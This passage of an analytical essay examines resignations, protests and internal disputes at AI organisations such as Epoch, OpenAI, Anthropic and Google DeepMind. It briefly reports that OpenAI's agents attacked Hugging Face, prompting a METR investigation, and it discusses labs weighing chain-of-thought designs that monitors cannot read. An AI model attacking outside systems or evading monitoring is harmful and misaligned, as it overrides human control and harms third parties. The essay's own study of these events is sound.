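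Liv Gorton, a researcher at Goodfire, left in early 2026, around the time of the essay. Other people's explanations for the departure are speculation, and the timing alone doesn't show that Gorton objected to intentional design or anything else in the company's plans.

### OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath

Epoch AI's trouble began with FrontierMath, a benchmark of original mathematics problems that it released in November 2024. Many of the problems would take a specialist hours or days. The following month OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had solved about 25% of the benchmark's problems, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Epoch did not disclose until around then that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions.

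Several of the mathematicians who wrote problems hadn't known about OpenAI's role. Some might have contributed anyway, since the work was interesting and paid. But any who didn't want to help a frontier lab had no chance to refuse, and a hard test can help a lab improve its models as well as measure them.

Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, admitted in January 2025 that Epoch had made a mistake. Its contract had barred it from revealing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and he said it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. He also said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems.

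Epoch planned to keep back the solutions to 50 problems as a check. If a model scored 25% on the problems OpenAI could see and much less on these 50, people would suspect OpenAI had trained on the answers. With only 50 problems, the check could catch large-scale cheating but would probably miss cheating on a small scale. If a model's true ability is 25%, the standard error of its score would be √(0.25 × 0.75 / 50), or about 6 percentage points, so anything between about 13% and 37% would be unremarkable.

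None of this shows that OpenAI cheated, and a frontier lab is a natural customer for a difficult test. Epoch's mistake was to agree to keep its funder secret. Contributors should have known who was paying when they decided whether to take part, and readers of the o3 announcement needed the same information to judge the score.

### Three researchers leave to found Mechanize

In April 2025 Besiroglu and two Epoch researchers, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, announced a company called Mechanize. Dyos (2025) reported in *A tech founder is getting skewered online after announcing his startup aims* that the company aims to "enable the full automation of the economy", starting with white-collar work. Barnett had already left Epoch, while Besiroglu and Erdil planned to stay about another month.

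Mechanize builds reinforcement learning environments, tests and training data. An environment might imitate an office worker's computer, with email, spreadsheets and a deadline, and score an AI agent on whether it finishes the job. Mechanize wanted these environments to teach agents to carry out long plans and recover from mistakes, which models did badly at the time. It soon concentrated on software engineering. This is plainly capabilities research, and nobody at Mechanize denied it.

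The founders expect automation to do a great deal of good by bringing explosive growth, higher living standards and products that nobody has thought of yet. Besiroglu argued that wages could rise because people would be more valuable in the roles AI couldn't fill, though this is in some tension with the plan to automate everything. Even if wages fell, he said, people also have income from rents, dividends and government welfare. This is less comforting to someone who owns no property or shares.

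Many people who worried about AI were furious. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, replied to Besiroglu's announcement by calling him a traitor. Epoch shared the news on social media and wished the founders well, which some readers took as an endorsement. Dyos reported that one critic said the announcement nearly confirmed that Epoch's research had been feeding directly into frontier capabilities work. The announcement was weaker evidence than that, because people can leave for a new job without having done the same work for their old employer.

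The more specific charge was that the founders had accepted money meant for AI safety and were now using the results to speed AI up. Barnett denied this, writing that he had never redirected money given for slowing AI down. He said Mechanize was a new company with separate funding and no plans to make meaningful use of the benchmarks, data or tools he had worked on before. As far as he knew, slowing AI was not mentioned in the grant that paid him, and he thought it absurd that he should have to agree with past donors for life.

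Barnett has the better case about the funding. His critics produced no evidence that any grant had gone to Mechanize, and one conceded that Epoch's main funder may have wanted to understand AI trends without accidentally causing capability gains, which is different from paying to slow AI down. One critic complained that the word "meaningful" made Barnett's denial vague, which it did, but that doesn't prove the accusation.

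The knowledge the founders took with them is harder to account for, because no contract or bank statement would record it. They had spent years studying where AI models improve and where they fail, which is very useful for deciding what to train the models on next. But most people take what they have learned to their next job, and Epoch published much of its research for anyone to use, including the labs.

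One critic suggested a time limit instead of a lifetime obligation. Many people would think badly of a lawyer who spent several years building a reputation at an environmental charity and then went straight to a timber company for a much higher salary, even if no documents changed hands. Governments often make officials wait before they work for companies they used to deal with. Epoch could reasonably have asked for a similar waiting period, but nobody has shown that it did, and it is unfair to blame the founders for breaking a rule that critics proposed after their departure.

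### What Epoch had promised

Whether the departure was a betrayal depends partly on what Epoch had led people to expect. Its defenders said it had always been a research group that measured AI progress and had never taken a side on safety. Its critics pointed out that it had sought support on the Effective Altruism Forum, where it appealed in February 2023 for money to fund its work through September 2025 and was still advertising jobs in December 2024. Many readers of that forum worry about AI, so it was natural for them to assume that Epoch did too.

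Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, said he had helped found it to gather evidence about AI and its risks. He had become more sceptical of the risks as he learned more, and had tried to be open about this, but he changed his mind often and explaining every change took time. His colleagues held a range of views. He also noted that people much more worried than him relied heavily on Epoch's data.

Sevilla's personal views upset people too. He supported faster AI development, partly because he wanted his older relatives to live to benefit from it. He wrote that he wouldn't accept a hundred-year delay even if it cut the chance of AI being bad for the world from 15% to 1%, because nearly everyone he knew would be dead by then, though he would seriously consider it if it cut the risk a hundredfold. He didn't think anyone faced such a choice, and he stayed at Epoch when he could have joined a major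 lab. But a donor who gave money in 2023 to reduce the risk from AI might reasonably have wanted to know the director's views.

One commenter asked whether an organisation whose views change should offer to return unspent donations. The answer seems to depend on what the donor was funding. A campaign group that raises money to ban something and then decides it is harmless should not spend that money promoting its new view. Epoch provided measurements, and a count of a company's chips is equally useful whatever the person counting thinks of AI, so donors who wanted good data got it. The director's views could still affect which projects Epoch chose, though, so an organisation in this position should tell its funders that its views have changed before it asks for the next grant.

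Barnett had also been very open about disagreeing with the usual arguments for AI risk, so a funder who wanted only staff who worried about that risk could have found out that he didn't.

### Hiring for shared values

Some critics concluded that organisations like Epoch should be more careful about whom they hire. An Epoch employee replied that this was likely to create an intellectual bubble. Safety researchers need to know how fast AI is progressing, and they would learn less from forecasters who all agreed with them.

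An invented example shows the trade-off. Suppose half of the qualified applicants are worried about AI and expect dangerous systems in 5 years, while the rest are relaxed and expect them in 30. A worried researcher has a 2% chance of leaving to start a capabilities company, and a relaxed one has a 10% chance. Epoch hires ten people:

| Hiring policy | Expected exits to capabilities companies | Average forecast |
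|---|---|---|
| Five worried, five relaxed | 0.6 | 17.5 years |
| Eight worried, two relaxed | 0.36 | 10 years |
| Ten worried | 0.2 | 5 years |

Hiring only worried people prevents about two-thirds of the exits, but it shortens the forecast from 17.5 years to 5 without any new evidence about AI. A reader who didn't know about the hiring policy would mistake the change for a discovery. Real researchers' opinions are less closely tied to their timelines, and some expect AI to take decades but still consider it very dangerous. An organisation could look for such people, though it would have fewer candidates to choose from.

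Screening job candidates might not have stopped Mechanize, because Besiroglu had been part of Epoch's leadership from the start and no hiring committee could have turned him away. His critics would have had to object to the founding team, or funders would have had to ask more questions before giving Epoch money.

Another proposal was to hire people regardless of their opinions if they agreed to some rules of conduct, such as not founding a company that undermined the organisation's work. Doctors and lawyers keep their clients' secrets despite their many disagreements, but a rule against revealing confidential information is much narrower than a rule against using what you have learned in ways your old colleagues dislike. A general rule against such use would also apply to people who leave OpenAI and warn the public about it, which few of Epoch's critics would want. A researcher who thinks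 AI is mostly beneficial is also less likely to promise not to build it, so the rule would exclude many of the same people as a test of beliefs would.

Money can bias forecasts as well. A forecaster who decides that AI will soon automate most jobs, and that this is good, can start a company and perhaps become very rich, while one who decides that AI is too dangerous to build has fewer ways to profit. Even an honest optimist may therefore stand to lose money by changing their mind, and hiring a mixture of people doesn't remove that pressure.

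Epoch could deal with some of this by publishing its data, its methods and the financial interests of the people who make its forecasts. Outsiders could then check the results without trusting anyone's motives, and a departing researcher would take away less that was new to competitors. A short waiting period, agreed in advance, could apply to staff who see a lab's confidential information. Researchers could still leave to build things that their former colleagues think are dangerous, and Epoch has to accept that risk if it wants to employ people who disagree about AI.

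## Resignation as a response to capabilities work

The founders of Mechanize left Epoch to do capabilities research. Other people have quit AI companies because they wanted no part in such research, or because they thought it was crowding out safety. Whether quitting helps depends largely on what the person could have achieved by staying.

The economist Albert Hirschman gave the standard account of this choice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). When an organisation gets worse, its customers or members can leave ("exit") or complain ("voice"). Loyalty makes people slower to leave, which gives complaints more time to work. In one of his examples, the Nigerian railway stayed bad even though its customers could switch to lorries. The customers who cared most about good service switched first, so the railway lost the people who would have complained loudest. An AI lab could lose its most worried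 staff in the same way.

Hirschman also saw that nobody can fully leave some organisations. Parents who move a child to a private school still have to live among the people the state school educates, and a researcher who quits a lab is still exposed to whatever it builds. When he was writing, few American officials had resigned over the Vietnam War. The more dangerous a policy is, the more important it seems to keep a sensible person inside. He saw how easily officials could use this as an excuse for never resigning, and a safety researcher at a frontier lab could reason the same way for years.

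### Four effects of leaving

If a capabilities researcher quits, the lab slows down slightly until it finds a replacement. If a strong researcher brings AI forward by about three days a year, a six-month vacancy would delay it by about a day and a half. If a safety researcher quits, the lab loses safety work, which is bad unless the researcher continues it elsewhere.

People who leave can also inform the public. Labs publish long reports on their own risks, but Amodei conceded in September 2026 that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). Former employees can supply some of what these reports omit, though confidentiality agreements still cover much of what they know.

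A resignation may press managers to change course, particularly if they fear that others will follow. Threatening to resign is often more useful than resigning, because managers who have already lost someone gain little by changing course. Alex Turner, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, tried to use such a threat against a military contract. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner (2026) writes that he thought Google wouldn't care if 100 ordinary research engineers quit, but might listen to ten people who were hard to replace, or even one.

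Leaving also removes a dissenter from the inside. This matters most when managers listen to the person and nobody else would raise the same objections. Suppose a safety lead has a 2% chance each year of changing a decision worth 100 units of safety, and would otherwise stay for three more years. By leaving, the safety lead gives up about 6 units. With more invented numbers, the four effects might add up like this:

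| Invented employee | Labour withdrawn | Public informed | Managers pressed | Dissent lost | Net effect of leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities engineer whom nobody consults | +1 | +1 | 0 | −0.5 | +1.5 |
| Safety lead whom managers listen to | −1 | +1 | +1 | −6 | −5 |
| Safety lead whom managers ignore | −1 | +1 | +1 | −0.5 | +0.5 |

The two safety leads differ only in whether managers listen to them, and that decides whether each should resign. But people are poor judges of their own influence, and managers have a strong incentive to make a valued employee feel heard. Turner suggests judging influence by results. If being included in decisions hasn't produced a single binding concession on the clearest ethical question the company has faced, he doubts it ever will. He adds that people who stay after the company crosses a line they had promised to defend teach managers to ignore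 their next promise too.

### OpenAI in 2024

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. Jan Leike led the team with Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and both left in May 2024. Leike wrote that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. He also complained in a post that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) revisits that post.

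Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had never come close to providing the 20% and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests. The promise was spread over four years, so how much was due in the first ten months is debatable. But Leike's complaint was more concrete than most, because the team could hardly do its job if OpenAI kept refusing it the chips it asked for.

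OpenAI dissolved the team, and before the end of May Leike joined Anthropic, another frontier lab, to do similar safety research, perhaps with better support. But OpenAI lost one of the few people senior enough to argue with its leaders about computing power.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, left in April because he no longer trusted it to behave responsibly when it got close to AGI. In August he told Fortune that the number of staff working on AGI safety had fallen from about 30 to 16. He said that people hadn't coordinated and were "individually giving up". The figures are his estimates, and some of the 14 may have left for ordinary reasons. Still, this is the closest parallel in AI to Hirschman's railway. People who leave one at a time also lose most of their bargaining power, because managers never face losing all 14 at once.

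Kokotajlo has probably had more public influence since leaving OpenAI than before. He now runs the AI Futures Project, the group that estimated how little Anthropic's training delay would slow dangerous AI. He could have made many of the group's forecasts at OpenAI, but the company might not have let him publish them.

### Sharma and Coxon at Anthropic

Mrinank Sharma led a safeguards research team at Anthropic and left on 9 February 2026. In his resignation letter, which he reprinted in *Why I Left Anthropic*, he wrote that the world was in peril from "a whole series of interconnected crises", not only from AI or bioweapons. He said he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, both in himself and at Anthropic, where people faced constant pressure to "set aside what matters most". He wanted to write and perhaps study poetry.

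Sharma was dissatisfied with Anthropic, but his letter is poor evidence about its capabilities research. The letter doesn't object to any particular project, product or hire, and it doesn't mention the company's commitment to pause, which Anthropic dropped 15 days after he left. He also praised his colleagues warmly and was proud of having put defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism into use. He had written internal documents about the pressures at Anthropic and about making the company more transparent to its own staff, but confidentiality agreements stopped him from sharing them.

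Jacob Coxon's resignation in September was much more clearly a protest against capabilities work. He had spent three years researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. He worked on pretraining there, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026), so capabilities work lost a researcher when he left. He also left the AI industry, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, rather than taking his skills to a rival.

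Coxon wrote on X that OpenAI and Anthropic were both racing towards AI that could improve itself and that neither was acting responsibly. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Coxon thought OpenAI's staff hadn't really taken in what was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff had taken it in, but believed they needed to build such AI first because no rival would be as careful. Zarkesh, who had left a few weeks earlier, later made much the same criticism.

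The announcement came on Tuesday 8 September, although Nolan dates it to Monday. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, says Tuesday, and Forlini (2026) gives the date as 8 September.

Coxon told Axios for its *Scoop* that he left Anthropic two months before any of his shares vested, so he gave them all up. This answers the common suspicion that AI researchers talk about extinction to make their companies sound powerful. He still has a financial interest through his OpenAI shares, but the restrictions he wants would probably make them worth less.

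Coxon also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he expected that it would, because companies under pressure to race "have to cut corners". Remmelt Ellen had hoped that safety-minded staff would expose malpractice at the labs, but Coxon had none to report. His post was a forecast by a well-placed person and gave outsiders little new evidence to check.

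The post reached far more people than any earlier resignation announcement. Forlini counted over 150 million views by 10 September, compared with the 6.1 million that Lichtenberg gives for Leike's post and roughly 1 million for Sharma's letter. The Associated Press wrote that Coxon's posts had reached more than 100 million people, but one person can account for several views.

Coxon was the least senior of the three, so timing probably explains much of the difference. Lichtenberg notes that the public had recently turned against data centres. In one survey, 64% of respondents said building them rapidly was not a good thing. He also cites the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein on "availability cascades", in which people find a claim more plausible simply because they keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the number of views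 doesn't show whether Coxon is right.

The replies from people who still worked at Anthropic are better evidence. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, wrote that "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that more senior employees tended to be more worried. Both had something to lose by saying so, and Hubinger was describing work he runs.

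Their replies also complicate Hirschman's contrast between exit and voice. Coxon's departure removed one dissenter, but it gave at least two others an occasion to speak publicly without leaving. Coxon seems to have wanted this, since he asked other lab researchers to consider whether to "call for different conditions", which they can do more effectively while the labs still need them.

### What followed Coxon's resignation

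*Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that dozens of members of Congress had called for urgent action within three days. Ted Lieu promoted his bill to require a human-operated "kill switch" in AI systems, and Ruben Gallego proposed a bipartisan select committee. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar promised a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. They introduced it later that month, but it hasn't become law.

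The Republican leaders, who controlled both chambers, showed little urgency, and the House had only four working days left before the election. One senior Democrat told Solender that Coxon was wrong and that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility, but supported the select committee, partly because it would spare their staff from having to learn about AI.

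Forlini complained that Coxon had failed to say what anyone should do. That is a little unfair, since CTech's *Gambling with our lives* reports that Coxon thought preventing a global race might eventually require a temporary ban on improving models. But he left most of the details to others, and members of Congress could respond to his alarm with whatever bill they already had.

In October Coxon testified voluntarily to the New York City Council, which was considering ten AI bills. Kokotajlo and Turner testified under subpoena. Coxon told the council that AI now wrote most of the code at the labs and that staff no longer checked it very carefully, as Stan (2026) reports in *'More likely than not that humanity loses control'*. This account is probably more useful to a legislator than his view that humanity will more likely than not lose control, because a law could require human review of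 certain code and inspectors could check compliance. But it becomes less useful with time, since Coxon can describe the labs only as they were when he left.

### Hiring as a reason to leave

There seems to be no documented case of someone resigning because an AI organisation hired capabilities researchers. People have given other reasons:

| Person | Left | Main stated reason | What came next |
|---|---|---|---|
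| Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI, April 2024 | Lost trust in the company | Forecasting and public warnings |
| Jan Leike | OpenAI, May 2024 | Products put ahead of safety, and too little computing power | Safety research at Anthropic |
| Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic, February 2026 | World crises and pressure on values | A period of silence and writing |
| Alex Turner | Google DeepMind, 2026 | Military contract | Unemployed when he published his essay |
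| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic, September 2026 | Race to self-improving AI | Public warnings |

Zarkesh's letter is also mostly about racing, and Gorton's reasons for leaving Goodfire aren't public. The public resignations are therefore not enough to show that capabilities hires drive safety researchers out.

Hiring could still contribute to resignations even if the letters don't mention it. A company hires its staff one by one, so a worried employee can rarely point to a day when it changed. Blaming new colleagues would also look like a personal attack, which a complaint about "racing" avoids.

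Suppose the detector group accepts the lab's $3 million and hires ten engineers to fit its detector into the lab's training system. The twelve original researchers are now 55% of the staff. If three of them resign in protest, the remaining nine are 47%, and the engineers hired for the work the three objected to become the majority. The engineers would also help interview the next candidates, and they might reasonably prefer people who are good at their own kind of work.

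Hiring at a large lab can also reduce a safety team's share of computing power without anyone deciding to cut it, because every new capabilities researcher has experiments to run. This may partly explain Leike's struggle for computing power, although any refusal of his team's requests was a decision. Staff who want to prevent this need to ask for a guaranteed share of hiring and computing power before the company grows, and for a way to check that the company keeps its promise. The 20% promise to Leike's team had no such check.

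### Project Maven and Google's pledge

The best example of a successful protest that included resignations is the one against Google's work on Project Maven. In 2018 the company was helping the Pentagon use AI to analyse drone footage. About 4,000 employees signed a petition against the work, and about a dozen resigned. In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. It then published AI principles that ruled out weapons and some kinds of surveillance. Turner writes that these principles led Google to drop its bid for a $10 billion Pentagon contract later in 2018.

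Nobody can separate the effect of a dozen resignations from that of 4,000 signatures. The resignations probably made the petition more credible by showing that some signatories would leave. The thousands who stayed also mattered, because managers could still lose them. The protesters also asked for something specific that Google could do while giving up little, which was to let one contract expire, whereas a lab would give up far more by leaving the race to superintelligence.

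After Google withdrew from Project Maven, other companies, including Palantir, carried on the work, so the protest changed what Google did without depriving the Pentagon of the technology for long. The protest also had a lasting effect on Google's reputation. Turner quotes a March 2026 New York Times report that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because of the 2018 protests and feared that it might back out again.

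The pledge lasted less than seven years. In February 2025 Google removed the bans on weapons and surveillance from its principles. In April 2026 it signed a deal that let the Pentagon use its AI for classified work, with ethical restrictions that Turner says are not binding. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind and co-wrote the 2025 announcement, told staff that the principles hadn't changed. Turner points out that this couldn't be true if the company had deleted the prohibitions.

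More than 600 employees signed a letter against classified work before Google accepted the deal. Turner had spent months campaigning inside the company. He wrote 25 pages of contract terms and oversight rules. He also collected about 250 signatures on a petition to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had signed a public pledge in 2018 never to support lethal autonomous weapons. Hassabis asked senior policy staff to evaluate the proposal, but as far as Turner knows they never did.

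Turner hoped that Dean would threaten to quit over Google's deal. He preferred to rely on one person because managers can break up a group, for example by offering its most senior members $15 million each to stay. Dean publicly supported Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon, but Turner saw no sign that Dean had made this threat, so the theory that one irreplaceable person could have stopped the deal remains untested. Turner resigned after Google signed it.

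Google did stop bidding for a drone contract, which Turner takes as a sign that its ethics review sometimes works. But the 2026 protest failed in its main aim, even though its organisers had the example of 2018 to learn from. By then the Pentagon was threatening to punish AI companies that refused its terms, and had already tried to punish Anthropic. Google's leaders may have been more afraid of the government than of their own staff.

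Resignations at the other labs have had unclear effects. OpenAI created a safety committee on its board 11 days after Leike posted his complaints, but didn't restore the computing power he had asked for. The clearest change after the 2024 departures was to the contracts OpenAI had used to silence people who left.

Coxon's case is harder to judge because Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* four days after Coxon's post. Ball says the essay gives two reasons for Amodei's change of mind: AI was now helping to build better AI across the industry, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Amodei dates the change to "the last few months". In July, he had signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for pacing AI development. Coxon's post may have affected when the essay appeared or how people received it, but Amodei was already moving towards support for pacing.

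### How often people leave in protest

Well-publicised resignations make leaving in protest look more common than it is. Suppose 100 people leave a lab in a year, four of them over safety. The news covers two of those four, who posted their reasons, and a well-known engineer who left to start a company. A newspaper reader would see two protests among three departures, although only 4% of all departures were over safety.

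Much of the coverage of departures isn't about safety. In June, for example, Fortune (2026) treated Google's loss of senior researchers, including Noam Shazeer, as a threat to the company's chances in the AI race. Turner says people who leave a top lab often join another and collect a large bonus. Those moves may do nothing to slow AI, and they attract less attention from people worried about AI.

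Observers also count some departures as protests on thin evidence. Lichtenberg's list of safety-motivated exits includes Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023, and Sutskever. Hinton said he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on Google, and that Google had acted very responsibly. Sutskever said when he left that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI safely, though he may have been being polite. When Dean left Google in August 2026, Turner credited him with honouring his pledge on weapons, but admitted that no public information tied his departure to the Pentagon deal.

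Far more employees object and stay than resign. Nolan reports that by September more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs had signed the July letter on pacing AI. Turner knew of only one other person who had left Google over the Pentagon deal, René Mayrhofer, a director of Android security. That makes two known departures over a deal that more than 600 employees had publicly opposed.

Some people leave over safety without saying so publicly, because they want another job in the industry or have signed an agreement not to criticise the company. The public cases may therefore understate the number of protest resignations while exaggerating their share of all departures. Kokotajlo's count for OpenAI suggests that quiet exits can matter more than famous ones, since most of the 14 people who left never became news. Labs could partly settle this by publishing how many safety staff they employ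 and how many leave each year.

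## How labs have handled internal disputes

Far more lab employees object and stay than resign, so how their managers respond matters a lot. Managers have restricted what employees may say, broken up teams, fired people, tolerated public criticism and sometimes changed a policy. A researcher who thinks the lab shouldn't be doing certain capabilities research needs to know whether anyone will listen to them unless they resign.

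### Contracts that silenced people who left

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, which barred them from criticising the company or revealing that the agreement existed. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, which they had already earned as part of their pay. Daniel Kokotajlo gave up at least 85% of his family's net worth rather than sign, according to The Decoder.

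The journalist Kelsey Piper revealed the terms that month. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He said he hadn't known about the clause and was embarrassed by it. Piper then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity. He may have signed them without reading closely. But departing employees couldn't know whether OpenAI would use this power, so the threat could work even if OpenAI never carried it out.

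OpenAI dropped the terms and wrote to former staff. Some letters released people from their promise not to criticise OpenAI, while others said only that OpenAI did not intend to enforce it. One former employee noticed that the letter lifted the ban on criticism but not the ban on mentioning the agreement, and had to ask for permission to say that the agreement had existed. People who had signed before 2019 did not always get a letter, but OpenAI released them if they asked. Agreements in which both sides had promised not to criticise each other seem to have stayed in force.

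By then some former OpenAI staff were working on AI policy or testing models, and outsiders did not know which of them had signed non-disparagement agreements. The public therefore could not tell whether those who didn't criticise OpenAI had chosen not to or were bound by contract. One defence was that the agreements changed little because people in such jobs avoid attacking companies anyway, which may be true of most of them. Anyone who had signed and then took a job that involved judging OpenAI should have disclosed the agreement, but the secrecy clause prevented it.

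Non-disparagement agreements are also blamed too much for silence. One former OpenAI employee who went on to evaluate models said that the fear of losing money had never affected any decision. Confidentiality agreements, which cover everything a person saw inside, mattered more, as did the labs' informal power to lose interest in a joint project or make life harder for a critic's former colleagues. A letter from OpenAI's lawyers would not remove those pressures.

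Anthropic's terms were narrower. A co-founder said in July 2024 that the company had never tied non-disparagement to vested equity, but had included standard non-disparagement terms in severance agreements by default and in some employment contracts outside the United States. Anthropic had decided that this conflicted with its mission and had been removing the terms since 1 June. It promised not to enforce the old terms against anyone raising safety concerns, and said people were free to disclose that they had signed them.

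The response was decent, but it came only after OpenAI's terms had caused a scandal. The co-founder also admitted that some earlier agreements were unclear about whether people could mention them. A safety company with a secret agreement of this kind should expect suspicion, as Goodfire later found.

All these contracts applied mainly to departing employees, but they also affected those who stayed. An employee deciding whether to trust management's account of a dispute would want to hear from the colleague who had just quit over it.

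Labs can also restrict what current staff publish. Tom Cunningham, an economist, left OpenAI in 2025 and accused it of silencing research, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, then wrote to staff that OpenAI should talk about hard subjects, but it was "not just a research institution" and had to take responsibility for outcomes. OpenAI denied suppressing research and said it had expanded its economic work.

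Both accounts could be accurate, since a company can publish more papers and still hold back the awkward ones. Kwon's reasoning would apply equally to a paper on how fast OpenAI's models were speeding up its own research. A company that feels responsible for solving a problem may want to have a solution before publishing, which could keep the problem private for a long time.

### Closed teams

OpenAI has repeatedly dissolved teams responsible for raising concerns about the company's direction. In 2024 it closed Jan Leike's team after a dispute over computing power it had promised the team. That October it closed the AGI readiness team, which advised on whether OpenAI and the rest of the world were prepared for very capable AI.

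OpenAI closed the team when its leader, Miles Brundage, left. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready, nor was the world, but he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would dispute this. He wanted to publish more freely and to be less biased than an employee could be. OpenAI said it supported his decision, and it moved his colleagues to other teams.

Brundage's managers at OpenAI could agree that the company wasn't ready and then close the team that had been telling them so. The remaining staff could still raise the subject, but they now had other jobs. Nothing in this suggests that OpenAI punished Brundage for his views.

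OpenAI's mission alignment team lasted from September 2024 to February 2026. Its members, about half a dozen people, helped staff and the public understand the company's mission. OpenAI called the team's closure a routine reorganisation and made its leader, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist". The closure came during a bad week for the industry's reputation, in which Tech Brew (2026) counted at least four prominent people "loud quitting" at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, including Mrinank Sharma.

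Four months before the closure, Achiam publicly criticised OpenAI for sending legal demands to nonprofits that opposed it. He wrote that this didn't seem great, and that saying so was possibly a risk to his whole career. He kept a senior job after the closure, and in July 2026 he signed a petition on slowing AI down. Both facts make it less likely that the closure was meant to silence him.

Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* described a pattern at tech companies in 2024. Idealistic employees meet resistance and speak out, and the company then dissolves their team and announces that the team's work is now everyone's responsibility. Platformer's examples include Frances Haugen at Meta and, in a slightly different form, Google's AI ethics team after the company fired Timnit Gebru.

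Spreading a safety team's work across other teams sometimes makes sense. An engineer who builds safety checks into every model may achieve more than an adviser who writes memos about them. This works less well for objections to capabilities research, because someone whose bonus depends on shipping the next model is unlikely to argue that it shouldn't be built.

### Dismissals for sharing information

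OpenAI fired two safety researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, in April 2024 for allegedly leaking confidential information, The Decoder reported. Aschenbrenner, who belonged to Leike's team, later gave his own account, which Mowshowitz discusses in *OpenAI #8*. He said he had shared a brainstorming document about safety with three outside researchers after checking it for sensitive information. He had also sent board members a memo criticising OpenAI's security, and he said the company told him the memo was why it had fired him instead of warning him. OpenAI denied that his concerns had led to his dismissal.

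A similar dispute began on 1 October 2026 with the news that OpenAI had fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that they had allegedly given information to an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI's spokesperson said an investigation had confirmed that they broke its policies and "the trust essential to our work" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026).

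Korbak, Wang and Balesni replied about a week later with *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety committee and two advisory groups. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. The investigation had no precedent, and they write that OpenAI was still developing its policies as the work went on. Korbak tried to follow the rules in place at the time. He said on X that OpenAI had told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, without giving details, although talking to METR was his job.

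Balesni worked on keeping models monitorable. Many safety checks depend on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. A lab might build a more capable model by letting it reason in a form that people can't read, and Balesni was trying to get several companies to promise to limit this. He says he kept his managers informed, discussed the work with board members and senior executives, and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Of the three cases, his comes closest to a dispute about capabilities research, because the promises he wanted might have kept OpenAI from building a more capable model.

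An executive had given Wang access to an email account for recruiting. When she no longer needed the access, she asked the IT department to remove it, but the department failed to. The executive's emails appeared in her inbox alongside her own. She opened a sensitive one by accident and says she reported it within minutes.

They also deny giving a news outlet the story that OpenAI was working on designs that are harder to monitor. They say the story damaged their own efforts to get companies to agree on limits.

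OpenAI said on 9 October that it had fired three safety researchers for a "breach of trust", and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI gave no further details. Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety above its near-term corporate interests.

The two sides contradict each other on at least one point that somebody could check. OpenAI says the policies were clear, while the researchers say some of them didn't exist yet. OpenAI could largely settle this by showing its safety committee the rules that applied when Korbak was talking to METR, with dates, and letting the committee publish its conclusion. Both sides could be right about much of the rest. Staff often ignore a written rule that nobody enforces, and a company that suddenly enforces it can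 accurately say they broke it.

Some evidence supports OpenAI's claim that it didn't fire them for their opinions. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had said publicly that monitorability was "fragile" and getting worse, and hundreds of OpenAI employees had signed the July petition and kept their jobs. Wang's account also gives little support to Balesni's explanation, since she describes an email mistake, not a conflict between safety and profit. But Korbak and Balesni were also talking to outsiders about OpenAI's models, which many people who agreed with them had never needed to do.

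Korbak and colleagues worry most about the people who remain. If conduct that was normal last month can now end a career, staff have to guess what is allowed. Suppose a researcher wants to discuss ten things with METR each month. The rules clearly allow seven, clearly forbid one and leave two in doubt. If a mistake leads to a warning, she discusses nine. If a mistake can get her fired and she no longer trusts her reading of the rules, she might discuss only three. OpenAI would then have prevented two possible leaks, but also four conversations that its rules allow.

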